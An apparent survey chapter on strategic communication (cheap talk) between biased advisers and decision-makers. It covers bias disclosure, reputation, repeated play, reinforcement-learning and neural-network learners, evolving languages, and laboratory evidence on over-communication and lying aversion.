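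In the second row, the manager always wants too much. If her bias is 0.24 and public, she can credibly say "small" only in the weakest 2 per cent of markets. If it is hidden, she says "small" in the weakest 10 per cent. The team leader now responds to "large" by building a plant of 0.583 instead of 0.51, because the message often comes from the less biased manager, who uses it only in stronger markets. When demand is very weak, that plant is too big even for the more biased manager, so she says "small" instead. The less biased manager becomes less precise, saying "small" in 24 per cent of markets instead of 30, but the team leader gains on balance. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, likewise find that hiding the bias can make the more biased party more precise, and that both sides often do better without disclosure.

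In the last row, disclosure helps the team leader, for much the same reason as in the contractor problem. If he knows that the manager shares his interests, she can tell him everything, and if he knows that she wants 7 million too much, he ignores her. If he can't tell which manager he has, the biased one always sends the highest message, and he responds by building 0.667. The unbiased manager can then reveal any market below 0.667 exactly, but she can't persuade him to build more, however strong demand is.

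*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) finds the same asymmetry. Any doubt about an analyst's incentives makes full revelation impossible. Under certain conditions, analysts who share investors' interests can convey bad news credibly but never good news. The model also has equilibria with broad ratings like those brokerages use.

Disclosing the principal's bias is most useful when it may reveal that the agent can trust her completely. If every possible principal is somewhat biased, disclosure may only help the agent correct for the bias in her messages, which gives the principal a reason to change them.

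The case is simpler when neither side knows the bias at the time the informed party speaks. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, the bias depends on a fact she can't observe, and talk works as if the bias equaled its expected value. If biases of 0.10 and 0.24 are equally likely, the expected bias is 0.17 and the team leader's average loss is 0.0497. A public report of the true bias would raise that loss to 0.0546. With biases of 0 and 0.34, the expected bias would still be 0.17, but the report would lower his average loss to 0.0417.

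Uncertainty about the bias also weakens the case for always obeying. In the table's last row, the team leader would lose 0.1225 if he promised to build whatever the manager asked for, much more than if he judged her messages. If her bias were always 0.175, the average in that row, he would do better to obey. In *Communication Breakdown*, Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) similarly find that when the expert's bias is uncertain, a decision-maker may do better to ask for advice than to delegate, contrary to Dessein's result.

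Disclosing an expert's conflict of interest can backfire even if the expert can't lie. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), the expert may have no information, or may have some and withhold it. A decision-maker who knows that the expert wants a high action takes silence as a sign of a low state, and so makes a larger mistake when the expert has nothing to report. If the bias is small, this can outweigh the benefit of disclosure. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The burden of disclosure* (2013) that disclosure could also reduce trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it.

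Chakraborty and Harbaugh's own model supports openness about the expert's incentives. It covers experts like the seller with two goods, whose advice stays informative when the buyer knows how much more the seller earns on one of them. Her advice also stays informative if there is a small enough chance that she has some other motive and so always recommends the same thing.

### Can the principal reveal her own bias?

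In *Communicating Bias*, by Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), an expert can talk about her bias before she learns the state. With the biases of 0.10 and 0.24, a manager with the larger bias would have to admit it. If the team leader believed her and they then played the two-message equilibrium, she would lose 0.136 on average. She could reduce this loss to 0.079 by claiming a bias of 0.10.

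The decision maker could reward an expert for admitting the larger bias by playing a more informative equilibrium afterwards. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that any reward large enough to make the more biased expert honest would also tempt the less biased one to claim the larger bias. So if neither side randomizes, a single expert can't reveal her bias in any equilibrium where talk about the state is ever informative. Two experts competing for one job can sometimes reveal theirs, because what they say about their biases also affects their chances of being hired.

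### Small doubts that build on each other

*Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication* (Miura and Yamashita, 2018) shows that large misunderstandings are possible even when both sides know that the manager's bias is small, say at most 1,000 euros in either direction. This can happen if the two sides have different beliefs about the bias and about each other's beliefs.

A chain of beliefs shows how:

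1. The manager wants 1,000 euros too much and thinks that the team leader takes her literally. She overstates by 1,000.
2. A team leader who expects this subtracts 1,000.
3. A manager who expects that correction overstates by 2,000.
4. A team leader who expects this subtracts 2,000, and so on.

Everyone in the chain responds correctly to what they expect. But if the thousandth manager meets a team leader who takes her literally, he builds a plant that is a million euros too large. Miura and Yamashita prove that, however small the limit on the bias, there are beliefs under which any action is possible in any state, even though the players would communicate perfectly if they both took for granted that there was no bias.

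The result requires agents to interpret the same message differently and principals to expect different reactions to it. If either condition fails, the possible actions stay within bounds. The theorem shows what can happen under some beliefs, but not how likely it is. It also allows the two sides to start from inconsistent beliefs about the bias, although a weaker version holds when their beliefs are consistent.

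### Trust that an opponent builds and spends

If the manager and the team leader work together repeatedly, he can judge her by her record. In Sobel's theory of credibility, a partner may be a friend or an enemy, and becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This gives even an enemy a reason to be honest for a while.

Suppose the manager and the team leader face two contractor projects in a row. The manager is either a friend, who always wants the right firm, or an enemy, who always wants the wrong one, and she is the same type for both projects. After the first project, the team leader learns which firm was right for it. As before, the manager gains 1 if he hires the firm she wants and loses 1 if he hires the other. The second project has k times the stakes of the first.

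On the second project she no longer needs to protect her reputation, so a friend tells the truth and an enemy lies. If he trusts her throughout, an enemy who lies on the first project gains 1 but is found out and earns nothing on the second. If she tells the truth on the first project, she loses 1 and then gains k by lying on the second, so waiting to lie is better when k is more than 2. The table shows the team leader's total payoff over both projects.

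| Chance of a friend | k | What an enemy does first | His total, using her record | His total, ignoring her record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | Lies | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | Tells the truth | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 3 | Tells the truth 7 times in 12 | 0.375 | 0 |

When k is 1, the agent benefits because he finds out whether the principal is a friend or an enemy. When k is 3 and the chance of a friend is 0.9, he learns nothing about her, but both a friend and an enemy would give him an honest instruction on the first project. An enemy would then mislead him on the later project, which matters more.

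In the last row, he would ignore her if there were only one project, since 0.7 is below his threshold of 0.8. With two projects, the enemy is honest often enough that the first instruction is right 87.5 per cent of the time, so he follows it. If it proves right, the chance that she is a friend rises to exactly 0.8. He then follows her second instruction two times in three, which leaves the enemy indifferent between lying at once and waiting.

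Sobel sees this kind of reasoning as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But a good record is weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems, because an enemy waiting for a bigger project has the same record as a friend. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque later studied a version in which advisers can also make honest mistakes, and found that the bad adviser still sometimes builds her reputation and sometimes exploits it.

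### Honest principals who are afraid to look biased

Concern for her reputation can also lead an adviser to lie to a principal whose interests she shares. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, a policymaker may suspect her of racism and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy that she thinks is wrong, even though she cares only about good policy.

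In his model, applied to the plant, the market is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the manager's data are right three times in four. She is equally likely to be well-meaning, sharing the team leader's interests, or an empire-builder who always wants a larger plant. The team leader learns the truth about the market after building, and the two then face a second, separate decision.

Suppose that a well-meaning manager always reports her data and an empire-builder always says "strong". If the manager says "weak", the principal knows that she is well-meaning. If she says "strong", her reputation suffers even if she is right. The principal's probability that she is well-meaning falls from 0.5 to 0.43 if the market turns out to be strong, and to 0.2 if it turns out to be weak.

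A well-meaning manager with good news must therefore choose between a better plant now and more influence later. With these numbers, she does better by lying if the second decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the first. Truthful reporting is then no longer an equilibrium, although she may still tell the truth part of the time.

Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the first message carries no information. As well-meaning managers say "weak" more often to protect themselves, the team leader learns less from hearing it, so saying it falsely does less harm. "Strong" becomes still more suspect, so even empire-builders have less reason to say it. Eventually the team leader learns nothing from either message, including who is well-meaning.

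In Sobel's model, a friend loses no reputation by telling the truth, because the enemy wants the agent to do the opposite of what is right and so neither message is typical of an enemy. One message is suspect in Morris's model, by contrast, because the direction of the possible bias is known. He finds that honesty becomes possible again if the bad adviser is equally likely to be biased in either direction, at least when there are only two messages.

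Advisers can also remain honest if they never make mistakes and care enough about the future, because the agent can then treat any wrong report as proof of bad intentions. The same is true if they can prove afterwards what their data showed.

Whether the team leader should track a manager's reputation depends on three effects. Empire-builders may lie less, and he may learn whom to trust, but well-meaning managers may stop telling him the truth. Morris shows that any of the three can outweigh the others. A longer relationship doesn't always help. In a version of the model with no final period, there may be no informative equilibrium even if well-meaning managers are extremely patient and empire-builders extremely impatient.

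### Threatening to stop listening

Repetition can help even when both sides know exactly what the manager wants. Suppose she has a bias of 0.05 and they build one plant after another, each in a new market. After each plant, he learns what the market supported. He believes her reports and builds exactly θ, but if she ever lies, he ignores all her later reports.

A lie gains her at most b², or 0.0025, on the current plant. Every later plant then costs her an extra 1/12, the difference between babbling and full honesty. If she values each plant at δ times the one before, she stays honest when

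b² ≤ (δ/(1 − δ)) × 1/12.

At a bias of 0.05, any δ above about 0.03 is enough. At a bias of 0.3, where one-off talk conveys nothing, δ must be above about 0.52. The threat therefore secures full honesty and reduces his loss to zero, unless the manager cares very little about the future or her bias is large.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare this strategy to the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me." They doubt that people would carry it out. After a lie, both sides would be better off forgetting it and going back to honest reports, and nothing prevents them from agreeing to that. The threat therefore doesn't deter someone who expects to be forgiven.

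They therefore consider only *weakly renegotiation-proof* equilibria, in which the players never reach a point where both would rather follow what the same equilibrium prescribes at some other point. Their main theorem is that the agent's payoff in such an equilibrium is at least a fixed amount below what full honesty would give it, however patient the players are. The theorem assumes some conflict of interest and a different best action for the agent in each state.

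What survives is a compromise. Take a politician who depends on a permanent official for information. One third of proposals are good, and he wants to approve only those, but she wants them all approved. In a single exchange she would call every proposal good, so he rejects them all and is right two thirds of the time. In a long relationship that is safe from renegotiation, he can be right up to almost five sixths of the time, as follows:

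- **Normally**, she reports honestly, and he approves all the good proposals and a quarter of the bad ones. He is wrong one time in six, and she gets half of all proposals approved.
- **After a lie**, she goes back to honest reports, but he rejects half of the proposals that she calls good. He is again wrong one time in six, and she can't get more than half approved, whatever she says.

These are the limiting values. The principal is willing to punish the agent because doing so leaves him no worse off than the normal arrangement. If he normally approved fewer bad proposals, keeping her honest would require a harsher punishment, and he would rather forgive her than carry it out.

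In the plant problem, the manager reports honestly and the team leader builds somewhat more than the market supports, but less than halfway to what she wants. With a bias of 0.05 and very patient players, Kivinen and Kuzmics's conditions imply that he has to add about 175,000 euros to each plant. His loss is then about 0.0003 and hers about 0.0011, compared with 0.0159 and 0.0184 in the best equilibrium of a single exchange. If she lies, he punishes her for a time by building no plant larger than about 9.03 million euros. The possibility of forgiveness reduces their gains from repetition only slightly.

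A larger bias makes the compromise worse for him. But if both are patient enough, he can keep his loss to about 0.017, about a fifth of his loss under babbling, however large her bias is.

These arrangements work only if the agent eventually learns the state, since otherwise it couldn't detect a lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics first assume that each side can see the other's whole strategy, including any randomization, and then show that most of their results hold if the two sides see only the state, the message and the action in each round. The plant compromise still works because it involves no randomization. The politician's compromise is harder to sustain, because the official can't tell from a single approval whether the politician is approving a quarter of the bad proposals. For such cases, Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that the two sides reopen their agreement only if both would gain more than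 some small amount.

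## Agents that learn the game by trial and error

The politician and the official can keep to their compromise because each can work out how the other would react to a lie. A simple learning program doesn't reason this way. It tries different actions, records the reward from each and gradually settles on whichever brought the most. It needs no information about the other side's interests, the odds of each state or even whether another side exists. Its design doesn't guarantee that it will reach any of the equilibria described so far, so researchers have to simulate such programs or analyse them mathematically to find out whether they do.

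### Learning from payoffs

*Q-learning* is one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, the general name for learning from rewards. A principal that uses it keeps a table with an entry for each combination of state and message. An agent's table has an entry for each combination of message and action. Each entry, Q(s, x), estimates the payoff from choosing x in situation s. After choosing x and receiving the payoff r, the learner updates that entry and leaves the others alone:

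Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + α[r − Q(s, x)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest payoff. Suppose a principal expects −0.05 from saying "large" in a certain market and gets −0.01. With α = 0.1, its new estimate is −0.046. (The full method also counts the value of later situations, but here nobody's choice affects the next state, so that term drops out.)

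The learner also has to try options that look worse, or it would never find out that some of them are better. A common rule is to choose x with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, x)/τ), where τ is the *temperature*. The learner experiments less as the temperature falls. If two messages have estimates of −0.01 and −0.04, the first is 1.35 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 0.1, and about 20 times as likely at 0.01.

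### Two learners

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two Q-learners play a version of the plant problem. The market could support 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with equal odds. The principal had six messages and the agent had 11 plant sizes to choose from. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases from 0 to 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a temperature that fell from 0.1 to about 0.0007 over the first million rounds. Neither learner could base its choice on what had happened in earlier rounds, so threats like those in the previous section can't explain any honesty that emerged.

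All of these runs settled, typically within a million rounds, and at all but a few biases they settled very close to an equilibrium. The exceptions were near 0.1, where full honesty stops being an equilibrium, and near 0.3, where informative talk becomes impossible. Even there, neither side could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by changing its strategy.

The table shows the best equilibrium at each bias, derived by applying the earlier indifference argument to six states. The last column gives the share of uncertainty about the state, measured as entropy, that the messages remove.

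| Bias | States that share a message | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | None | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 56% |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 36% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 1 | 25% |
| Above 0.3 | All | 0% |

The learners' messages became steadily less informative as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the best equilibrium or the second best, which becomes the best at a higher bias. Condorelli and Furlan find that the learners settle on the second best when the principal is almost indifferent between honesty and lying. At a bias of 0.14, for example, the best equilibrium leads to plants of 0, 0.3 and 0.8. In the weakest market the principal wants 0.14, which is only just closer to 0 than to 0.3, so it gains little by being honest.

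At biases below 0.1, the learners fell short of the best equilibrium, though more experimentation brought them closer to it. They learned to be fully honest only when the bias was almost zero, and by about 0.05 they were already using the grouping in the table's second row.

The general pattern also held with three or nine states, with other loss functions and with extra messages, which the principal learned not to use. But when weaker markets were more likely than stronger ones, the agent could earn less than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the principal gained. An agent that interprets messages correctly can't do worse on average than if it ignored them. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect this happens because the agent sometimes has several equally good actions.

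### A learning principal and an agent who knows its habits

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) kept the learning principal but paired it with a more sophisticated agent in *The Algorithmic Advantage*. They have in mind a rental platform such as Airbnb, whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts and learns from what the hosts do. At every moment, the agent knows how often the principal sends each message in each state, and it takes the best action given that knowledge. It can't tell whether a particular message is an experiment, and it doesn't try to influence what the principal learns.

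When interests coincide, babbling doesn't last. Suppose the principal happens to use one message slightly more often in strong markets. The agent responds to that message with a slightly larger plant, which suits strong markets better and weak ones worse. The principal therefore learns to send the message more in strong markets and less in weak ones, and the agent responds with an even larger plant.

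Calvano and colleagues prove that, when the temperature and the rate of experimentation end up low enough, the principal can settle only into habits that meet three conditions:

- If two states share a message, every state between them uses it too.
- The middle state shares its messages with no other state. If the principal sends some message only as an experiment, the agent learns nothing from it and builds 0.5. That is exactly right in the middle state, so the principal learns to send it there.
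- Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one.

These conditions limit how much information can be lost. With 21 states, the worst pattern they allow has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle, with the largest groups at the ends. Even then, both players get 98 per cent of what they could gain from full honesty, and this minimum approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. The share ranged from 98.0 to 99.5 per cent in 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, and from 98.5 to 99.7 per cent in another 1,000 that started from full honesty.

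Even the learners that started out fully honest became slightly less so because of experimentation, although both sides wanted the same thing. Suppose the principal is honest nine times in ten and otherwise picks a message at random. When the agent hears "0.1", it allows for the chance that the message is random and builds 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. If it hears "0.05", it builds 0.095. In a market that supports 0.1, the principal therefore gets a better plant by saying "0.05". It learns to exaggerate, and states near the ends of the range come to share messages. This sharing can persist after most of the experimentation has stopped. But when the temperature fell very slowly, the simulations nearly always reached full honesty.

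The results are very different when the principal is biased. Calvano and colleagues prove that with 21 states and any bias above 0.025, half the gap between neighbouring states, the principal never settles into an equilibrium or any other fixed behaviour.

In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the principal kept using one message for a group of the strongest markets. Below that group, each market had nearly its own message at any given time, but that message kept changing because the principal learned to send the one previously used for a slightly stronger market. The message for the weakest market fell out of use, so the agent came to treat it as uninformative and responded with a plant of about 0.5. The principal then began to send it in markets near the middle, and the cycle continued.

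On average, both sides did better in these cycles than in the best equilibrium. The messages stayed informative because the agent followed every change in their meaning, and the principal benefited too because its loss is still the agent's loss plus b². But slower cooling, which helped when interests coincided, lowered the principal's payoff here, so a designer who doesn't know whether interests coincide can't tell which cooling speed is best.

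Condorelli and Furlan's learners thus settle into the kind of equilibrium that Calvano and colleagues prove a learning principal must leave. The results probably differ because of how the agent responds to messages the principal no longer uses. In Condorelli and Furlan's model, the agent revises its response to a message only when it hears that message, and experimentation eventually stops. Once the principal drops a message, the agent's response to it stays the same, and the principal has already learned that this response isn't worth having. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the principal never completely stops experimenting, and the agent knows that a message sent only as an experiment carries no information. The agent responds with 0.5, which is what a principal with a bias of 0.1 wants when the market supports 0.4. The principal can therefore be tempted to abandon its current code and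 send an unused message.

Calvano and colleagues report that their results also hold for an agent that learns, as long as it learns faster than the principal. They conjecture that talk would be less informative if the agent learned more slowly.

### Neural networks that invent their own codes

Earlier experiments, which used neural networks instead of tables, at first suggested that learners with conflicting interests wouldn't talk at all. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which two networks divided up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network knew only its own values for the items. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal or time ran out. If time ran out, both got nothing. Both players had private information and both acted, so neither was simply the principal.

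In some versions each player could see the other's proposals, and in some the players could exchange cheap talk in the form of strings of symbols with no fixed meaning. "Selfish" players received only their own reward, while "prosocial" players received the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows the average joint reward as a share of the maximum possible.

| Players | No communication | Cheap talk only | Cheap talk and visible proposals |
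|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Cheap talk helped only the prosocial players. A separate program that read their messages correctly predicted the second player's value for an item 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. For selfish players it was right only 25 per cent of the time, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation was necessary for language to emerge, though they suspected that selfish players might learn to talk if they met repeatedly.

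Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021). They worked for several weeks with help from the original researchers but couldn't reproduce the selfish players' results with cheap talk. In the original experiment, cheap talk had led to a fairly even but unstable split. In theirs, the player who moved first took nearly everything with or without it.

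Noukhovitch and colleagues then gave the players a much simpler way to communicate, in which each could reveal or hide any part of its proposal. The second player revealed its proposals, but the first learned not to communicate and hid everything. This made sense because the first player did better when neither could see the other's proposals. They next changed the rules so that a game ended only when one player repeated the other's last proposal. Both players now did badly without communication, but when selfish players had cheap talk, they learned to communicate and both did better, although they still got far less than they could have.

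In the same paper, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested how far the two sides' interests can diverge before they fail to learn useful communication. The principal sees a random point on a circle and sends one symbol, and the agent then picks a point. The bias is the number of degrees by which the agent's ideal point is further round the circle than the principal's. Each side's loss is the angle between its ideal point and the chosen one. Without communication, each loses 90 degrees on average. The researchers tried seven biases from 0 to 180 degrees, with 100 combinations of settings for each. The lowest total loss rose with the bias, and the agents communicated usefully up to a bias of 90 degrees. At 120 degrees, the messages became chaotic and conveyed almost nothing. At 180 degrees, one side's gain was the other's loss, and the messages were uninformative after some early instability.

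This game has no counterpart to the partition equilibria of the plant problem, because those require each interval to be 4b longer than the one before, which is impossible all the way round a circle. As in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, talk was informative even though the learners generally never settled on fixed strategies. The experiment therefore shows that learners with conflicting interests can communicate, but not that they find Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. Condorelli and Furlan's later simulations provide evidence that they do, at least for small tables.

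A low total loss can also be misleading. When the principal sent a number instead of a symbol, the total loss was lower and the messages looked more informative. But at biases of 120 and 150 degrees, the agent had usually learned to work out its own ideal point from the message, while the principal's loss was about equal to the bias. The principal would have lost only 90 degrees by always sending the same message, so it clearly wasn't playing a best response. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation and count an exchange as communication only if both sides benefit.

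To choose between training runs, they suggest adding the squares of the two losses. For example, at a bias of 120 degrees, losses of 60 and 60 have the same total as losses of 0 and 120, but the squares add up to 7,200 for the first pair and 14,400 for the second. They warn that even the best run by this measure may involve manipulation.

Messages can also look informative when nobody uses them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found learners whose messages revealed their own next actions but had no effect on the other learner. Examining only the messages can't detect this. A test must also measure whether the other learner's actions depend on them.

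### When the agent learns and the principal can plan

Now suppose only the agent learns, while the principal can plan ahead and may even know how the agent learns. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies this case over many rounds. In each round, the agent first uses its past experience to choose a response to every possible message. The principal then chooses a rule for sending messages, sees the state and sends a message.

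Learning by trial and error removes the difference between cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion, in which the principal commits to a disclosure rule in advance. A learning agent responds to how well each action has worked after each message in the past, without considering the principal's promises or incentives. If she follows the same rule for long enough, the agent learns what her messages mean, whether or not she promised to follow it.

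How much the principal can earn depends on how the agent learns. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned in hindsight by using the best fixed response to each message. A *no-regret* method makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero, whatever the principal does. A *no-swap-regret* method must also pass a stricter test that allows corrections such as "whenever I chose R after this message, I should have chosen M". Let U* be the principal's best payoff with a binding rule.

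| How the agent learns | What the principal can earn per round |
|---|---|
| No regret | At least U*, minus a multiple of the square root of average regret |
| No swap regret | At most U*, plus a multiple of average swap regret |
| Only by adding up past payoffs | Sometimes much more than U* |

The first two results require that every state is possible, that each of the agent's actions is strictly best under some belief, and that the agent has no private information. These conditions hold in the example of the expert and the policymaker, in which the expert earned 3 from cheap talk and 3.83 with a binding rule. If the policymaker is a no-regret learner, the expert can eventually get as close as she likes to 3.83 without making any promise. She should be slightly more honest than her best rule requires, because that rule leaves the policymaker indifferent, and a learner might then choose the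 action she doesn't want.

The principal can lose much more from the agent's mistakes than she can gain. Suppose the agent's average payoff is 0.01 lower than it could be. The agent might be making mistakes in a tenth of the rounds, each lowering its own payoff by 0.1 and possibly lowering the principal's by a lot. Her average loss could then be around 0.1, while her average gain from the agent's mistakes could be at most around 0.01. Both amounts go to zero as the agent's average swap regret does, so she ends up with about U*.

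An agent that chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far is easier to exploit. Lin and Chen illustrate this with a game in which states A and B are equally likely. Each cell shows the principal's payoff and then the agent's, and 0.1 stands for a small positive number.

| State | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

(In the paper's table, the principal gets −2 from M in state A, but the calculation that follows uses 0.) With a binding rule, the principal can earn no more than 0, because the agent prefers M to R whenever B is the more likely state. Against this learner, she can do better by changing what her messages mean halfway through:

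1. **In the first half**, she sends message 1 in state A and message 2 in state B. The agent learns to choose L after message 1 and M after message 2, and she earns nothing.
2. **In the second half**, she swaps the messages. After message 1, the state is now B, and L soon builds up a negative total. M would now be the right choice, but its total is still negative from the first half, so the agent chooses R. This earns the principal 2 each time.
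3. After message 2, the state is now A, but M has such a high total from the first half that the agent keeps choosing it until near the end. She earns nothing from these rounds.

Over both halves, the principal averages about 0.45 per round, while the agent's gains and losses cancel out. Yet the agent has no regret, because no fixed response to either message would have earned it more. It does have swap regret, because M would have earned it 1 whenever it chose R after message 1. The scheme works because the agent gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones. Several standard no-regret methods do the same, so having no regret isn't enough to protect a learning agent from a principal who changes her code.

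### Languages that evolve

Populations can also learn without any individual keeping a table, because successful strategies spread. Calvano and colleagues mention Christina Pawlowitsch's 2008 result that a population can get stuck with a poor code even when everyone's interests coincide. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite Wagner's 2012 result that some information gets through even in a game of pure conflict, as long as the population never reaches a stable state.

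*Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* (Krieger, 2023) studies the cases in between. The main version of the model has a population of speakers, the principals, and a population of listeners, the agents. There are three equally likely states, 0, ½ and 1, and three words. Listeners can choose 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and they want to match the state. Speakers want listeners to choose either that same action or a higher one, depending on the state, and Krieger compares 12 patterns of speaker preferences. He measures misalignment by counting the quarter steps between the two sides' ideal actions in each state and adding up the three counts.

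In each generation, individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring. The offspring copy their parents imperfectly, by observing a sample of the parents' choices, and about one in a thousand adopts a random strategy instead. Every simulation starts with a perfect language, in which each state has its own word.

After 1,000 generations, speakers typically still used all three words if misalignment was below 2. At levels from 2 to 4 they tended to use two, although at 2 the result depended on which states interests differed in. Above 4 they usually used only one. The most common languages were generally the most informative ones possible in equilibrium. This agrees with the static arguments for the equilibrium with the most intervals. But every population began with a perfect language, so the result is better evidence that informative talk survives than that it emerges from babbling.

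The words also changed meaning. Speakers began to use the word for an intense state to describe milder states, and listeners responded to it less strongly. Speakers then switched to another word to get a strong response. These changes happened more often when interests were further apart. They resemble the cycles in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, although the agent in those simulations adjusts at once, while the listeners here adjust over generations.

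Every 500 generations, Krieger also introduced a new word, which listeners at first took to mean the most extreme state. When mutations were common, speakers who used every available word did as well as those who used only two, because some listeners still responded strongly to the old words.

Krieger compares this with intensifiers such as "very", "really" and "so", which lose force as people overuse them and sometimes come back into fashion. In two decades of British football reporting, claims that players gave 110 per cent appeared first, then claims of 120, 130 and 140 per cent, though the older figures stayed in use. The pattern fits the model, but newspaper counts can't show that a conflict of interest caused it.

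## How people and language models play the game

People and language models already have a language when the game begins, whereas a learning program has to discover through rewards what its symbols mean. People and models also bring habits from ordinary conversation, where speakers mostly tell the truth and listeners mostly believe them. Experiments show how far those habits persist when interests differ.

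### People with common interests

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) review the laboratory evidence in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*. In one experiment, six principals and six agents met in changing pairs for 20 rounds. There were two states, two actions and two messages, A and B, which at first meant nothing. Pairs succeeded 48 per cent of the time in the first round, no better than chance, but 74 per cent in the tenth and 95 per cent in the last. Everyone could see which messages principals had sent in each state in earlier rounds. In a later experiment with three states and no such record, players arrived at a full code in only three of ten sessions.

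Even people who speak the same language need time to settle on efficient instructions. Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer had pairs of students describe photographs of offices to each other. One description began as several sentences about three people looking at charts on two computers and shrank to "PowerPoint". Then the experimenters merged the pairs. One pair had been calling a picture "Uday Rao", after a professor who looked like a man in it, and the newcomer had no idea who that was. Work slowed after the mergers and never regained its earlier speed, although everyone still wanted the same thing.

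### People reveal and believe too much

John Dickhaut, Kevin McCabe and Arijit Mukherji ran the first test of Crawford and Sobel's predictions in 1995. They used four states and four actions, and let the principal name a single state or any run of neighbouring states, so she could be as vague as she liked. Four principals and four agents played 12 rounds in changing pairs. As the bias grew, messages carried less information, actions matched the state less well and agents earned less, as the theory predicts. The theory matched the details less well, since several equilibria fitted people's behaviour at a low bias and none fitted it at higher biases.

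Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006) ran an experiment in which the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and the agent could choose any whole number from 1 to 9. Again, messages became less informative as interests moved apart. But when the bias was so large that only babbling was an equilibrium, principals told the truth more often, and agents believed them more, than equilibrium predicts. Economists call this *over-communication*, and many experiments since have found it.

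If the agents had interpreted the extra information correctly, both sides would have gained from it. But average payoffs in Cai and Wang's data were close to those of the babbling equilibrium.

### Limited reasoning or a dislike of lying

Cai and Wang's explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead, starting from honesty. In this *level-k* model, a player at each level gives the best response to an opponent at a lower one. For example, suppose the principal always wants the action to be 6 higher than the state.

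| Level | What the principal says | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The true state | Takes the message literally |
| 1 | 7 in state 1, and 9 in every other state | Chooses 1 after "7" and 6 after "9" |
| 2 | 9 in every state | Chooses 5 after "9" |

The level 1 principal expects a literal agent, so she names the number closest to what she wants. The level 1 agent expects this, so it chooses 6 after "9" because 6 is the average of 3, 5, 7 and 9. The level 2 principal always prefers 6 to any lower number, so she always says "9". Her message then carries no information and the level 2 agent ignores it, which is the babbling equilibrium.

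Cai and Wang assigned participants to a level if its rules matched more than 60 per cent of their choices, and could classify three quarters of them. Very few were at level 0. Most principals were at level 1 or 2. Agents were most often at level 2 or "sophisticated", meaning that they chose the best response to how principals actually behaved. This mixture can explain why over-communication didn't raise payoffs, because the more trusting agents seldom met the more honest principals. It can also explain why "9" was by far the most common message, which equilibrium theory can't explain because any message would work equally well in a babbling equilibrium.

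The rival explanation is that people dislike lying. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani modelled this by adding a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In the plant problem, suppose that the manager says m when the market supports θ, and that this costs her k(m − θ)². If the team leader subtracts c from every figure he hears, she chooses m to minimise

(m − c − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)².

In equilibrium, she adds the amount he subtracts, so m = θ + c, and this minimizes her loss only if c = b/k. With a bias of 0.05 and k = 0.5, she adds a million euros to every figure and he subtracts it, so he always learns the truth even though every figure is false. A larger exaggeration would get her a larger plant, but the extra penalty would outweigh the gain. This equilibrium requires a range of markets with no upper limit, because otherwise a manager in the best markets would have no larger figures to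 report.

Several experiments bear on which explanation is right. Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer tracked principals' eyes as they played. Principals looked too much at the payoffs for the true state and too little at those for other states, as they would if their reasoning began from the truth. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies. Guilt could explain this, but so could the effort of working out a lie.

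Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters found better evidence that people avoid lies when they can. A leader knew whether a joint project had low, intermediate or high value, and in the intermediate case wanted a follower to think it was high. When only precise messages were available, leaders often said "high" in the intermediate case. When they could also send vague messages, they did that instead. Since leaders reported low and high values truthfully, followers could have inferred from a vague message that the value was intermediate. They failed to do so, which is the only reason the leaders' reluctance to lie didn't hurt them.

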